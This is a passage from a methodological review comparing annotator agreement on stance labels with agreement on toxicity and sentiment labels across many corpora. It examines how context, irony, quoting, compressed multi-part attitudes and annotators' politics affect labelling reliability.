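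The answer format may explain part of the gap between 0.62 here and 0.22 in ToxiChat. Workers rated agreement on an 11-point scale from −5 to 5, and the researchers calculated an ordinal alpha, which counts answers of 3 and 4 as near agreement. A similar weighting also gave the higher of the two coefficients in *Beyond Polarization*. The format can't by itself explain why stance had the highest alpha in the survey, because the questions about niceness, attacks and emotion also used scales and an ordinal alpha. Sarcasm was the only yes-or-no question, so its 0.22 is hard to compare with the rest.

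The quotations probably helped too. Abbott and colleagues chose them because they clearly link a response to the text it answers, so workers didn't have to find the target in a long post. A clear target should help with stance more than with niceness, since a reader can often recognise an insult without knowing what provoked it. But every pair in the survey had a quotation, so there are no pairs without one to compare them with.

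The third explanation is that people go to a debate site to take sides. Even when a response didn't open with a marker such as "really" or "yes", workers read it as disagreement about half the time. In ToxiChat, "disagree" was the rarest label. When judgements spread across the scale, alpha is higher for the same amount of disagreement between workers. Open disagreement in a response is presumably also easier to recognise. These two effects are hard to separate, but both come from the material rather than the kind of label. Workers could also answer "can't tell" when they were unsure about agreement, which may have kept some of the hardest cases out of the calculation.

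### Stance and sentiment in the SemEval-2016 tweets

Sentiment, or the tone of a text, is another intrinsic label. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) collected stance and sentiment labels for the SemEval-2016 competition. At least eight people judged each tweet's stance towards a target such as atheism or Hillary Clinton. The researchers set aside the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of annotators chose the same stance. A few months later, at least five people judged the sentiment of each remaining tweet without seeing the target.

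On these remaining tweets, annotators matched the majority label 81.85% of the time for stance and 85.6% of the time for sentiment. Before the filtering, the stance figure was 73.1%. Comparing 73.1% with 85.6% would exaggerate the difference, because nobody labelled the sentiment of the discarded tweets, and it may also have been hard to judge.

Even the gap of nearly four points is difficult to interpret. The filter raised measured agreement on stance relative to sentiment, because it removed tweets for poor agreement on stance, not sentiment. But sentiment had smaller groups of annotators, and it is easier to match the majority in a group of five than in a group of eight. If everyone tossed a coin between two labels, they would match the majority 69% of the time in groups of five and 64% in groups of eight. This five-point difference shrinks to about one point when each person has an 80%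 chance of choosing the more popular label.

The base rates also raise agreement on sentiment more than on stance. About 61% of the tweets were negative and only 7% were neither positive nor negative, while 49% were against the target and 26% were neither for nor against it. Chance agreement is therefore about 48% for sentiment and 37% for stance. Correcting the two published figures for chance, as kappa does, gives 0.72 for sentiment and 0.71 for stance. This removes almost all of the gap, though the calculation is rough because it treats an annotator's match with the majority label as a match between two annotators. Allowing for the filter, sentiment was probably slightly easier to label than stance.

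Mohammad and colleagues also asked whether each tweet expressed an opinion about the target, about something else or about nothing. On the same filtered tweets, annotators matched the majority only 68.9% of the time. That is 13 points lower than for stance, although both questions concern how a text relates to a target. The difference is more than three times the gap between stance and sentiment.

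### Corpora from 2026

*Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026) makes nearly the same comparison as ToxiChat, but with more balanced stance labels. Five Danish political science students labelled 5,839 pairs of English tweets, mostly about American politics, with at least three students per pair. They marked whether the reply contained hateful elements, whether it contained constructive elements, and whether it agreed with the tweet it answered. Alpha was 0.50 for the agreement labels, 0.46 for hatefulness and 0.45 for constructiveness.

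The final English labels were 39% "agree", 38% "disagree" and 23% "unclear", while only 16% of replies were hateful. Those shares imply chance agreement of about 35% for stance and 62% for hatefulness, which puts raw agreement at about 67% and 80%. These estimates are approximate because the shares include about a thousand pairs from Reddit and Gab, a far-right social network. Even so, stance had lower raw agreement than hatefulness but a higher alpha, the reverse of the pattern in ToxiChat. The result also weakens the case that stance labels need quotations to be reliable, since these tweets were ordinary replies.

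For *Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labeled 996 Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. Fleiss' kappa was 0.56 for stance, 0.49 for sentiment and 0.53 for sarcasm. Agreement varied more by subject than by type of label. Kappa for stance was 0.71 on the school year and 0.48 on the other two subjects. On electric cars, agreement was slightly higher for sentiment than for stance (0.489 against 0.479).

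Most disagreements about stance in these tweets were over whether a tweet took a side at all, and annotators had the same difficulty with sentiment. Of the stance disagreements, 66% were between "none" and one of the two sides. Only 13% of the tweets ended up with the label "none", and if annotators had labelled at random in the final proportions, that label would have been involved in only about 37% of their disagreements. Of the sentiment disagreements, 68% were between "neutral" and either "positive" or "negative".

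*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that relational labels are less reliable than toxicity labels. Three annotators per language read just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, each in its thread. They labelled whether each comment might be toxic and whether it was a "counternarrative", meaning an argued reply to the previous comment that offers another perspective. Average kappa was 0.42 for toxicity and 0.19 for counternarratives, and it was lower for counternarratives in every language.

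A counternarrative differs slightly from a stance because it must give an argument as well as disagree. Annotators have to recognise both, and disagreement about either lowers kappa. The gap between counternarratives and toxicity also varied widely. In English and Dutch, where experts did the labelling, kappa for counternarratives was only 0.03 and 0.07 lower than for toxicity. In the other four languages, where students did it, kappa was 0.24 to 0.34 lower. The gap was smaller in English and Dutch partly because the experts agreed less about toxicity than most of the student groups did. Expertise may not be responsible for the difference, since the languages also differed between experts and students.

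The table lists the five corpora that have chance-corrected agreement figures for both stance and toxicity labels. The raw figures are the percentage of label pairs that match, and those in the third and fourth rows are derived from other published numbers.

| Source | Relational label | Label about the text | Alpha or kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baheti and colleagues | Stance | Offensive | 0.22 and 0.42 | 85% and 83% |
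| Abbott and colleagues | Agree or disagree | Nice or nasty | 0.62 and 0.46 | Not published |
| Dencker and colleagues | Agreement with the earlier tweet | Hateful | 0.50 and 0.46 | About 67% and 80% |
| Albalawi and colleagues | Stance | Sentiment | 0.56 and 0.49 | 74% and 67% |
| Schouten and colleagues | Counternarrative | Toxic | 0.19 and 0.42 | Not published |

The relational label is more reliable in three corpora and less reliable in two. Reliability roughly follows the share of texts that take a side, not the type of label. About 77% of the English replies labelled by Dencker and colleagues took a side, as did about 87% of the Arabic tweets, and forum debaters take sides readily. In ToxiChat the share was about 11%. For counternarratives it is unknown, so that corpus can't be used to check the pattern. Five corpora are too few to establish a general rule, but they are enough to reject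 the idea that stance labels are unreliable simply because they concern two texts.

The comparison supports the more limited warning that the favourable reliability figures from debates are a poor guide when researchers want to find the few replies that endorse something among many that don't, as in ToxiChat. Toxicity labels are also less reliable when toxicity is rare.

A language model's labels show the same pattern. In *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a small model to label comments on corrections posted to Weibo, and checked it against human labels for 200 comments. The model matched 78.5% of the human stance labels and 80.5% of the toxicity labels, but kappa was 0.69 for stance and 0.45 for toxicity. Always choosing the most common label would have matched 48% of the stance labels and 76% of the toxicity labels. These figures compare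 a model with people, so they don't show how well people agree with each other.

### Is toxicity a property of the text alone?

The comparison so far has treated toxicity as an intrinsic label, but it is partly relational if annotators need the previous comment to decide whether a reply is toxic. Researchers have tested this by having people label the same comments with and without the preceding conversation.

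Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two separate groups. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion title and the comment it replied to. Three people in each group judged every comment. The final label differed between the groups for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were labelled toxic only when context was shown, and four only when it was not.

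The 5% change is large relative to the number of toxic comments, because nearly all the comments were harmless under either condition. The group without context labelled 11 comments as toxic and the group with context labelled 16, with seven comments on both lists. The groups therefore disagreed on 13 of the 20 comments that at least one of them labelled toxic. Some of those differences must be ordinary disagreement between two small groups of people. Context didn't make annotators more consistent. On a separate sample of 123 texts, alpha was 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it.

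*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 10,000 comments from news sites. About ten people had already rated each comment without its parent, and the researchers asked five others to rate it with the parent visible. They scored each comment by the share of annotators who found it toxic. The score stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. When they reduced the scores to toxic or non-toxic, 94.7% of comments kept the same label.

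The falling scores are weaker evidence than they look, because ten people are more likely than five to include someone who objects. If every annotator had a 2% chance of calling any comment toxic, with or without context, the score would still fall for about 17% of comments and rise for about 9%. The individual examples are more persuasive. One commenter asked whether another person was revealing "innate bigotry and racism", and 70% of annotators found the comment toxic on its own. None did once they saw the parent comment, which accused newcomers of ruining the environment in their own country and coming to do the same again.

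In a third experiment, Menini and colleagues had the same annotators label about 8,000 tweets twice, first without context and then, three months later, with up to five earlier tweets from the conversation. The share labelled abusive dropped from 18% to 10%, according to the summary in *Graphically Speaking* (2025). Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) re-examined these tweets in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* and found that 12% of the labels had changed, 81% of them from toxic to non-toxic. Together, these figures mean that more than half of the tweets first labelled toxic lost the label when annotators could see the earlier tweets.

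One of the researchers read every tweet whose label had changed and concluded that context was needed in 55% of cases. In another 31%, the annotators had made a mistake in one of the two rounds, and in the remaining 14% the tweet was unclear with or without context. By that count, which is one person's reading, about 7% of all the tweets had a label that depended on the conversation.

Context made Wikipedia comments look more toxic and tweets less so, probably because the material differed. Anuchitanukul and colleagues examined a sample of tweets whose labels changed with context. Those no longer labelled toxic mostly followed neutral conversation, and many used swear words only for emphasis. Those newly labelled toxic more often followed negative messages. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) found changes in both directions within one dataset of posts about eight social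 groups. Added context tended to make posts about Muslims, Black people and women look more toxic, and posts about the other five groups less so. A language model wrote the added comments, though, so the result shows that context can change judgements but not how often real conversations do.

For most comments, the toxicity label doesn't depend on the conversation, chiefly because most comments are plainly harmless. The label depends on the conversation much more often for comments that someone considers toxic. In one Wikipedia example, a comment calls someone "inherently stupid" and the reply is "Great argument!" Whether the reply is offensive depends on whether it is sincere, which is a question about stance.

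The two labels in ToxiChat overlap in the same way. Workers saw the whole thread when they judged offensiveness, and 90.7% of the Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment were also labelled offensive. If a worker misses the agreement in a politely worded reply, the offensiveness label is probably wrong too. So part of the disagreement about offensiveness may be disagreement about stance.

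Lin and colleagues tried to separate the two labels with rules. They told their model to judge only the commenter's own language and to ignore abuse in the post being answered. If a comment repeats someone else's insult, it is toxic under the instructions only if the commenter adds abuse or adopts the quoted words, and deciding whether they have adopted those words is a judgement about endorsement.

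## Why do careful annotators disagree about stance?

In most of the corpora described so far, annotators disagreed mainly over whether a text takes a side at all. This can happen for several reasons. One annotator may know something about the writer that another doesn't. Two annotators may understand a text equally well but differ over which label fits a writer who likes half of a policy. The writer may be joking or repeating someone else's words, some replies make no sense to anybody, and annotators sometimes make mistakes. These problems need different remedies. Telling annotators more about the writer, for example, won't help them agree on how to label someone who likes half of a policy.

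### Too little context, or too much

*ConStance* (Joseph, Friedland and colleagues, 2017) uses a tweet to show how much a label can depend on what the annotator sees. Before a debate in the 2016 US presidential campaign, a Twitter user wrote, "Settling in for #debatenight Hoping to hear an adult conversation". The tweet alone favours neither candidate, but the user's profile mentions enjoying Hillary Clinton. The researchers took 562 tweets about Clinton or Donald Trump and asked Mechanical Turk workers which candidate each tweet's author supported. At least three workers judged each tweet under each of six conditions.

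The table shows how often workers matched the majority in their own condition. The last column gives the F1 score of a program trained on those majority labels and tested on 318 other users, whose stance the researchers had worked out from everything they could find.

| Shown with the tweet | Match with majority | F1 of trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Picture, name and handle | 0.83 | 0.68 |
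| Full profile | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Two previous tweets | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Two previous political tweets | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Party registration | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| All conditions pooled | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Joseph and colleagues cite the low pooled figure, and the fact that all six majority labels matched for only 43% of the tweets, as signs that workers who saw different context reached different answers. Neither figure is good evidence of this, because small groups would produce both patterns even if context had no effect. Suppose every worker had a 77% chance of choosing the more popular of two labels, whatever context they saw. On average, workers would agree with their group's majority 77% of the time in groups of 18 and 82% of the time in groups of three. Six groups of three would all reach the same majority label for 42% of the tweets.

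The direction of the errors is better evidence. The researchers built a statistical model in which the context may hide a user's true stance and the worker may misjudge what is visible. The model estimates both distortions from the pattern of labels. It implies that a worker with perfect judgement who saw only the tweet would recognise a Trump supporter about 65% of the time, choose "neutral" about 35% of the time and almost never choose Clinton. Workers who saw the user's party registration erred the other way, picking a side where the model inferred none. The researchers also read 90 tweets that workers had labelled differently depending on the context they saw, and found that those who saw the party were often wrong because they paid too little attention to the tweet.

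Party registration nevertheless tied for the highest agreement in the table. Some of that agreement must have come from workers reading the same registration instead of the same text, and that part is no evidence that they understood the tweet.

Two careful annotators can disagree because one is judging the tweet and the other its author. Joseph and colleagues define stance as a stable property of the user, so by their definition a worker who marks the debate tweet "neutral" has made an error. If the label is meant to record what the text expresses, that worker is right and the user's profile is irrelevant. The study also left out replies, for which the most important context is the post being answered.

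### Do the labels match what authors say about themselves?

A later paper, *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021), tested whether annotators can recover an author's own view. The researchers used a US survey whose respondents could volunteer their Twitter handles, and labelled 1,372 tweets by 1,129 respondents for stance on Trump, face masks, covid vaccines and lockdowns. Five of the researchers did the labelling, with two assigned to each tweet and a third person settling disputes. The five were fairly homogeneous, which limits how much their own politics could have contributed to the disagreement.

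The annotators also recorded their confidence, and were told to choose "very confident" only when a tweet stated its stance openly. When both were very confident, they agreed on almost every tweet. When only one was, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.7 and 0.9. Neither annotator was very confident about 61% of the tweets on lockdowns, and alpha for that 61% was 0.40. Agreement was thus much lower when annotators had to infer a stance than when the tweet stated it.

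Even when annotators agreed with each other, their label did not always match the view the user had given in a survey. Excluding anyone neutral, about 30% of the users labelled pro-mask or pro-vaccine had given the opposite answer in the survey, as had about 25% of those labelled anti-Trump. The anti-mask, anti-vaccine, anti-lockdown and pro-Trump labels matched the survey more than 90% of the time.

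Those rates depend on the sampling. The researchers drew roughly equal numbers of supporters, opponents and neutral respondents for each target, whereas 66% of the survey respondents were pro-mask and only 15% anti-mask. If the error rates stayed the same but the sample matched the survey's proportions, about 9% of the users labelled pro-mask would be opponents of masks, and up to a third of those labelled anti-mask could be supporters. The label for the rarer view would then be less reliable, the reverse of the published pattern.

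Annotators almost never identified the people whose survey answers were neutral. One reason is that the survey counted respondents who were "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated as neutral, while annotators mostly chose "neutral" for tweets with no sign of a stance. Timing also mattered, because people often tweeted months after the survey, and some who had resisted the vaccine later posted about getting it. But when the same person answered the survey twice, the two answers matched much more often than a tweet matched a survey answer, even over similar gaps in time. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people are also willing to express different things in tweets than in surveys. If so, some of the labels that don't match the survey accurately record what people posted.

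### Targets with several parts

Those annotators had the most trouble with lockdowns, partly because the word covers so many things. About 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling, and most of those came from exhausted parents. One widely shared tweet cited a study finding that "Staying at home with kids is more stressful than going to work". A parent could share that tweet and still think schools should stay closed.

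Annotators may see each part of a mixed attitude clearly, but they have to compress the parts into one label, and they weight them differently. Zhang calls this the projection problem. One of his examples is "Climate change is real, but carbon tax will destroy the economy". With "climate change is a real concern" as the target, an annotator who prioritizes the science chooses "favor", and one who prioritizes the policy chooses "against".

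To test the idea, Zhang had three graduate students label 60 texts on each of five targets, taken from three existing datasets. A language model proposed recurring themes in the texts, and the research team settled on three dimensions per target. For school closures, these were health and safety, equity and access, and criticism of government policy. The students gave each text an overall label and a label on each dimension, with "N/A" for dimensions that the text didn't address. If the students judge the dimensions alike and differ only in how they weight them, they should agree more on the dimensions than on the overall label.

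They did so in all 15 comparisons, both in raw agreement and in AC1. Zhang's choice of AC1 matters, though, because it rises as labels become lopsided. The published figures allow a rough conversion to alpha. Raw agreement and AC1 together fix the chance term that AC1 uses:

Aₑ = (Aₒ − AC1) / (1 − AC1).

With K labels, the expected disagreement in alpha is about (K − 1)Aₑ, so

α ≈ 1 − (1 − Aₒ) / [(K − 1)Aₑ].

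K is 3 for Anthony Fauci and school closures, where "neutral" was an option, and 2 for the other targets.

| Target | AC1, overall | AC1, dimensions | Alpha, overall | Alpha, dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School closures | 0.21 | 0.75, 0.81, 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.53, 0.72, 0.30 |
| Climate change | 0.56 | 0.86, 0.77, 0.90 | 0.14 | −0.10, 0.11, 0.39 |
| Anthony Fauci | 0.58 | 0.88, 0.84, 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.79, 0.69, 0.49 |
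| Abortion | 0.81 | 0.96, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73, 0.28, 0.16 |
| Joe Biden | 0.87 | 0.95, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.83, 0.83, 0.81 |

Measured by alpha, agreement is clearly higher on the dimensions than on the overall label in only six of the 15 comparisons, and five of those six concern school closures and Fauci. Among the other nine, the climate dimension about biodiversity, for example, had raw agreement of 87.5%, but about 94% of the judgements fell on the same side, and random labelling in that proportion would produce 89% agreement. Alpha may understate agreement when labels are this lopsided. Still, the higher raw agreement on the abortion and Biden dimensions could come entirely from their being more one-sided than the overall label, in which case compression isn't needed to explain it.

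The advantage on school closures is too large to explain that way, but it has another problem. Zhang excluded "N/A" judgements when calculating agreement on the dimensions. If one student thought a text opposed the government's policy and another thought it didn't address the policy, their disagreement wasn't counted. Suppose two annotators each find that 30 of 60 texts address a dimension, but only 20 of these are the same texts, and they choose the same side on 18 of the 20. Agreement by Zhang's method is 90%. They also agree that 20 texts don't address the dimension, so if "N/A" counted as a label, agreement would be 38 out of 60, or 63%.

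The overall label had no "N/A" option, so a text that took no side on school closures still needed one of the three labels, and any disagreement about it counted. Annotators of other corpora find it hardest to tell a text that is irrelevant to the target from one that is neutral towards it. In pilot tests for *ConStance*, workers confused the two when labelling tweets, and Joseph and colleagues gave up on separating them. Students who had to decide between "N/A" and "neutral" on each dimension may well have had the same trouble. Zhang doesn't report how often they chose "N/A", so the size of the effect is unknown.

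The statistical evidence is also weaker than Zhang's p < 0.001 suggests. That figure treats the 15 successes out of 15 as independent, but the three comparisons for each target share the same texts and the same overall label. Counting each target once gives five successes out of five, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

Compression remains a plausible explanation for the disagreement about school closures, and the trouble with lockdowns in the 2021 study also supports it. Broad principles may cause disagreement too. In *Misleading through Inconsistency* (Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber, 2025), at least five people judged whether pairs of political statements were consistent, inconsistent or unrelated. In one example, the first statement says that the family deserves special protection, and the second says that parents should pay for daycare themselves. The wording doesn't conflict,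 so whether the second statement goes against the first depends on what the reader thinks protecting families involves. Alpha across the 698 pairs was 0.51.

### Quoting and reporting

A person can repeat a claim in order to reject it. Philosophers distinguish between using words, as in "Bananas have a peel", and mentioning them, as in "'Bananas' has seven letters". *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to replies that challenge hate speech and misinformation. For example, one post calls the covid vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and a reply repeats the phrase to say that it is inaccurate. Across 1,826 such pairs, the reply shared more than three consecutive words with the original on average. Online writers often leave out the quotation marks that would show they are repeating someone else's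 words.

A reply that opposes a target can contain the target's exact wording, so an annotator who skims may mistake it for support. Gligorić and colleagues measured how often language models made this mistake. GPT-4, which was current at the time, misclassified about a fifth of the replies to hate speech as uses of the hateful phrase. They didn't test human annotators, so the human error rate could be much lower, particularly when the rejection is as plain as "is inaccurate".

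Reports are harder to judge, because a reporter may give no verdict. Linguists study a closely related question, called speaker commitment, which is whether a speaker presents a claim as true. Small changes in wording can change the answer. In Jiang and de Marneffe's *Do You Know That Florence Is Packed with Visitors?*, a speaker who asks the title question seems to believe that Florence is packed, but one who asks "Do you *think* that Florence is packed with visitors?" doesn't. Ohio State University's *Evaluating state-of-the-art models of speaker commitment* explains that "John did not discover that Bill lied" commits the speaker to Bill having lied, while "John didn't say that Bill lied" leaves it open.

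For *The CommitmentBank* (2019), de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser collected 1,200 passages that end in this kind of construction. People interpret some of these passages differently, and Zhang and de Marneffe used the collection to separate those from the passages people agree on.

Annotators need a rule for claims that a writer passes on without comment. Otherwise, one annotator may treat a shared headline as support because the writer chose to share it, and another may treat it as information. The guidelines in *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025), for example, label the author's view of a purely reported event "unknown".

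Readers seem inclined to see more opinion in a comment than its writer intended. Chang, Cheng and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood*, surveyed 9,174 people about comments they had written on Facebook and 7,129 people about comments they had replied to. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how far the comment was meant to express an opinion, writers gave an average of 3.4 and repliers 3.8. The two groups described different conversations, so the gap can't be traced to particular misreadings. If annotators share this tendency, they will sometimes record a stance where the writer meant only to pass something on.

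### Irony and polite agreement

Irony can reverse a stance without changing a word, and outsiders often miss it. *iSarcasm* (2019) asked people to label their own tweets as sarcastic or not, then had three outsiders label the same tweets. Kappa between pairs of outsiders was only 0.36 to 0.39. By majority vote, the outsiders missed 26 of the 87 tweets that their writers had meant sarcastically. Of the 111 tweets they marked as sarcastic, 50 were meant sincerely.

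The paper's conclusion that outsiders' labels for sarcasm should not be trusted is a little strong. The published counts give a kappa of 0.51 between the outsiders' majority label and the writers' own labels, which is higher than the agreement between any two outsiders. Three outsiders together recovered the writer's meaning better than you would expect from their disagreements, but someone who relies on a single annotator doesn't have that advantage.

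Replies are no easier to label. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) describes the English Perspectivist Irony Corpus, for which 74 people judged whether replies on Twitter and Reddit were ironic, typically five people per reply. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports a disagreement rate of 66% for the corpus. If that means at least one person dissented on 66% of the replies, each annotator had roughly an 80% chance of choosing the more popular answer.

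Experts also disagree. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), a study of argument quality, one expert saw no irony in a post and rated its argument very weak, while another thought the irony made the argument highly effective.

Irony can't explain most disagreement about stance, however. An annotator who takes a sarcastic "Great idea" literally will mark support where others mark denial, but such reversals were rare in the French tweets. Irony could cause more disagreement by leaving annotators unsure, so that they choose the no-stance class, though we can't tell from the French labels how often that happens.

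Mild agreement is a less obvious problem. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) includes an item in which someone says "yeah i can believe that". Four annotators judged whether this meant that the speaker agreed with what the other person had said. Two thought it did, and two thought the remark left it open. Both answers are reasonable, because people say this both to endorse a claim and to show that they are listening. This is only one item, but annotators face the same choice whenever a reply is sympathetic but doesn't explicitly say whether the speaker agrees, including in chatbot replies to upset or opinionated users.

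### Replies that make no sense

Baheti and colleagues suspected that incoherence lowered agreement on the chatbot replies in ToxiChat, but there is little direct evidence that incoherence lowers agreement on stance labels.

A reply can look incoherent when the tweet it answers is missing. In the instructions for their 2021 study, Joseph and colleagues warned annotators that some replies no longer linked to the original tweet, apparently because someone had deleted a tweet in the conversation. The annotators still had to guess the user's stance, even from a profile picture if there was nothing else, and mark the guess as "not at all confident". When both annotators had to infer the stance, agreement ranged from moderate to worse than chance. Before comparing the labels with the survey, the researchers sensibly dropped every tweet that either annotator had marked "not at all confident", since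 guesses about an unreadable reply reflect the annotator more than the reply.

### Separating mistakes from defensible readings

Labels alone don't show which disagreements are slips and which are label variation, meaning defensible differences in reading. The most direct way to find out is to ask the annotators. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, in which an annotator decides whether one sentence makes another true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Like stance labels, these labels describe a relation, but they concern what follows from a text rather than what its writer supports.

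Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. They could choose more than one label for a pair. At least a month later, each of them saw all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if every annotator who had given it rejected their own reason for it.

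In one pair, the first sentence says a newspaper's price for preprinted inserts might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. Two of the four annotators chose "neutral" because the first sentence gives no maximum, and everyone accepted their reasons. One chose "entailment", but all four, including that annotator, later rejected the reason. The fourth chose "contradiction" because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but withdrew the label on seeing it again, although two of the others found the reason acceptable.

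The annotators gave 878 different labels across the 500 pairs, and 129 of these (15%) were errors by this definition. Alpha was 0.35 at the start and 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that annotators had withdrawn. It reached 0.69 when they instead kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators had accepted.

The figure of 0.69 is less informative than the rise to 0.50, because removing labels that most people reject is bound to raise agreement. But the rise to 0.50 doesn't purely reflect corrected slips. Annotators saw one another's reasons before judging their own, so some may have been persuaded out of a defensible reading. Peer support was also an imperfect guide to which labels people would withdraw. Annotators had withdrawn only 47 of their 100 labels with the least peer support.

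Much variation remained after the withdrawals, with an average of 1.5 labels per pair, though the researchers had drawn the pairs from a collection of sentences on which people were already known to disagree. The study shows that in such material, mistakes and defensible differences both occur, often on the same item.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these judgements to see where the variation came from. In their model, the chance that one person accepts another's label depends on the item, the person who gave the label, the person judging it, and the particular pairing of the two people. The item effect should dominate if people disagree because some items are hard for everyone, whereas the labeller and pairing effects should dominate if people have stable and different ways of reading. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data better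 fit stable differences in how people read.

Their results only partly support this. The variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for labellers. By the test they set out, the labeller and pairing effects should have been much larger than the item effect, but they were much smaller. The large judge effect means that some people accepted more reasons than others, which could reflect leniency as easily as a different way of reading. In four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own work, so part of the pairing effect may be loyalty to their own reasons. Four people are also too few to measure how much people in general differ.

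*EVADE* (2025) used language models to write and check the reasons for labels, which would make the procedure cheaper. But a model's reason isn't evidence of why a person chose a label, and we need the person's own reason to tell a careless mistake from a considered reading.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested their method only on English textual inference, but it suits several problems with stance labels. An annotator who marked a sarcastic reply as agreement would probably withdraw the label after reading a colleague's note that the writer was joking. Annotators who disagreed about the carbon-tax tweet would probably keep their labels and accept each other's reasons. The method would help less when the parent post is missing, because the annotators could all give sensible reasons for their labels and still be wrong about what the reply meant.

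## Does it matter who the annotators are?

Annotators' politics, gender or background may affect how they read a reply. If so, a team drawn mostly from one group could agree closely and still produce labels that another group would reject. The most direct evidence on stance is a study of news about global warming, in which the annotator's party made a detectable but very small difference.

### Climate statements and the annotator's party

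In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020) extracted 2,050 statements from US news articles, leaving out the person or body each was attributed to. Eight Mechanical Turk workers labelled each statement as agreeing with, disagreeing with or neutral towards the claim that global warming is a serious concern. In all, 398 workers took part, and most judged 30 to 50 statements. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 over five rounds, and the vast majority of disagreements were between neutral and one of the other two labels. "The global warming debate is over" received all three labels, understandably, since either a climate scientist or a sceptic could have said it.

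Luo and colleagues expected climate sceptics to choose "agree", the label for sentences that treat global warming as a serious concern, more often than other people. Someone who thinks the danger is small may read a moderate sentence about it as alarmist. The psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland described this kind of shift in *Social Judgment* (1961). In their account, people judge other positions by comparison with their own. A statement close to their own position seems closer than it is (assimilation), and a statement far from it seems further away (contrast), as a moderate sentence may to a sceptic.

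Different workers saw different statements, so a simple count of labels by party could mislead. The researchers instead fitted a model in which annotator j's response to statement i depends on the sum

ηᵢⱼ = qᵢ + wⱼ.

Here qᵢ is how far the statement leans towards "agree", and wⱼ is how far the annotator does. Two thresholds, c₁ and c₂, turn the sum into probabilities. With g as the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, the chance of "agree" is g(ηᵢⱼ − c₂), the chance of "disagree" is 1 − g(ηᵢⱼ − c₁), and "neutral" takes the rest. The model is hierarchical because each annotator's lean comes from a distribution that depends on the annotator's traits Xⱼ:

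wⱼ ~ Normal(β·Xⱼ, σ²).

The coefficients β give the average lean of a group, such as Republicans, while σ allows annotators in the same group to differ. This makes it less likely that a few Republicans with unusual labeling habits will create a false party effect.

Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to choose "agree", and women were about 1.04 times as likely. The party estimate stayed between 1.04 and 1.06 whichever other traits Luo and colleagues added to the model. The final label was "agree" for about 38% of the statements. If other annotators chose "agree" at that rate, Republicans would choose it about 40% of the time, and replacing eight non-Republicans with eight Republicans would add only 0.15 "agree" labels per statement.

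The direction of the party effect fits contrast but doesn't establish it. American women tend to worry more about climate change than men, so contrast should make them choose "agree" less often, yet they chose it more often. The model could also understate the effect. A sceptic might shift a moderate warning towards "agree" through contrast and a mild doubt towards "disagree" through assimilation. Because the model gives each annotator the same lean on every statement, these opposite shifts would partly cancel.

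Party is also an imperfect stand-in for belief. Suppose half of the Republicans and a tenth of the other annotators were sceptics, and only sceptics leaned towards "agree". A ratio of 1.05 between Republicans and the other annotators would imply a ratio of about 1.13 between sceptics and everyone else. Luo and colleagues asked annotators for their own views on global warming, but the published estimates cover only party, gender, age and education.

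### When annotators know who is speaking

The climate statements had no named speaker. When annotators can see who is speaking, their beliefs about the speaker may affect the label, whatever their own politics. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements each on immigration from election manifestos. They attached party names at random and left some statements without one. Coders were more likely to label a statement pro-immigration if it was attributed to the Greens. The names of mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect. The results suggest that coders relied on party names when a statement was ambiguous.

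The result for the populist radical right party is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, coders were less likely to call a statement anti-immigration when it carried that party's name. This would be a contrast effect, with coders finding the statement mild for such a party. But a later paper, *Whose truth is it anyway* by van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), describes coders in that study as more likely to see the party as opposed to immigration. The two accounts can't both be right, so only the result for the Greens is safe to use.

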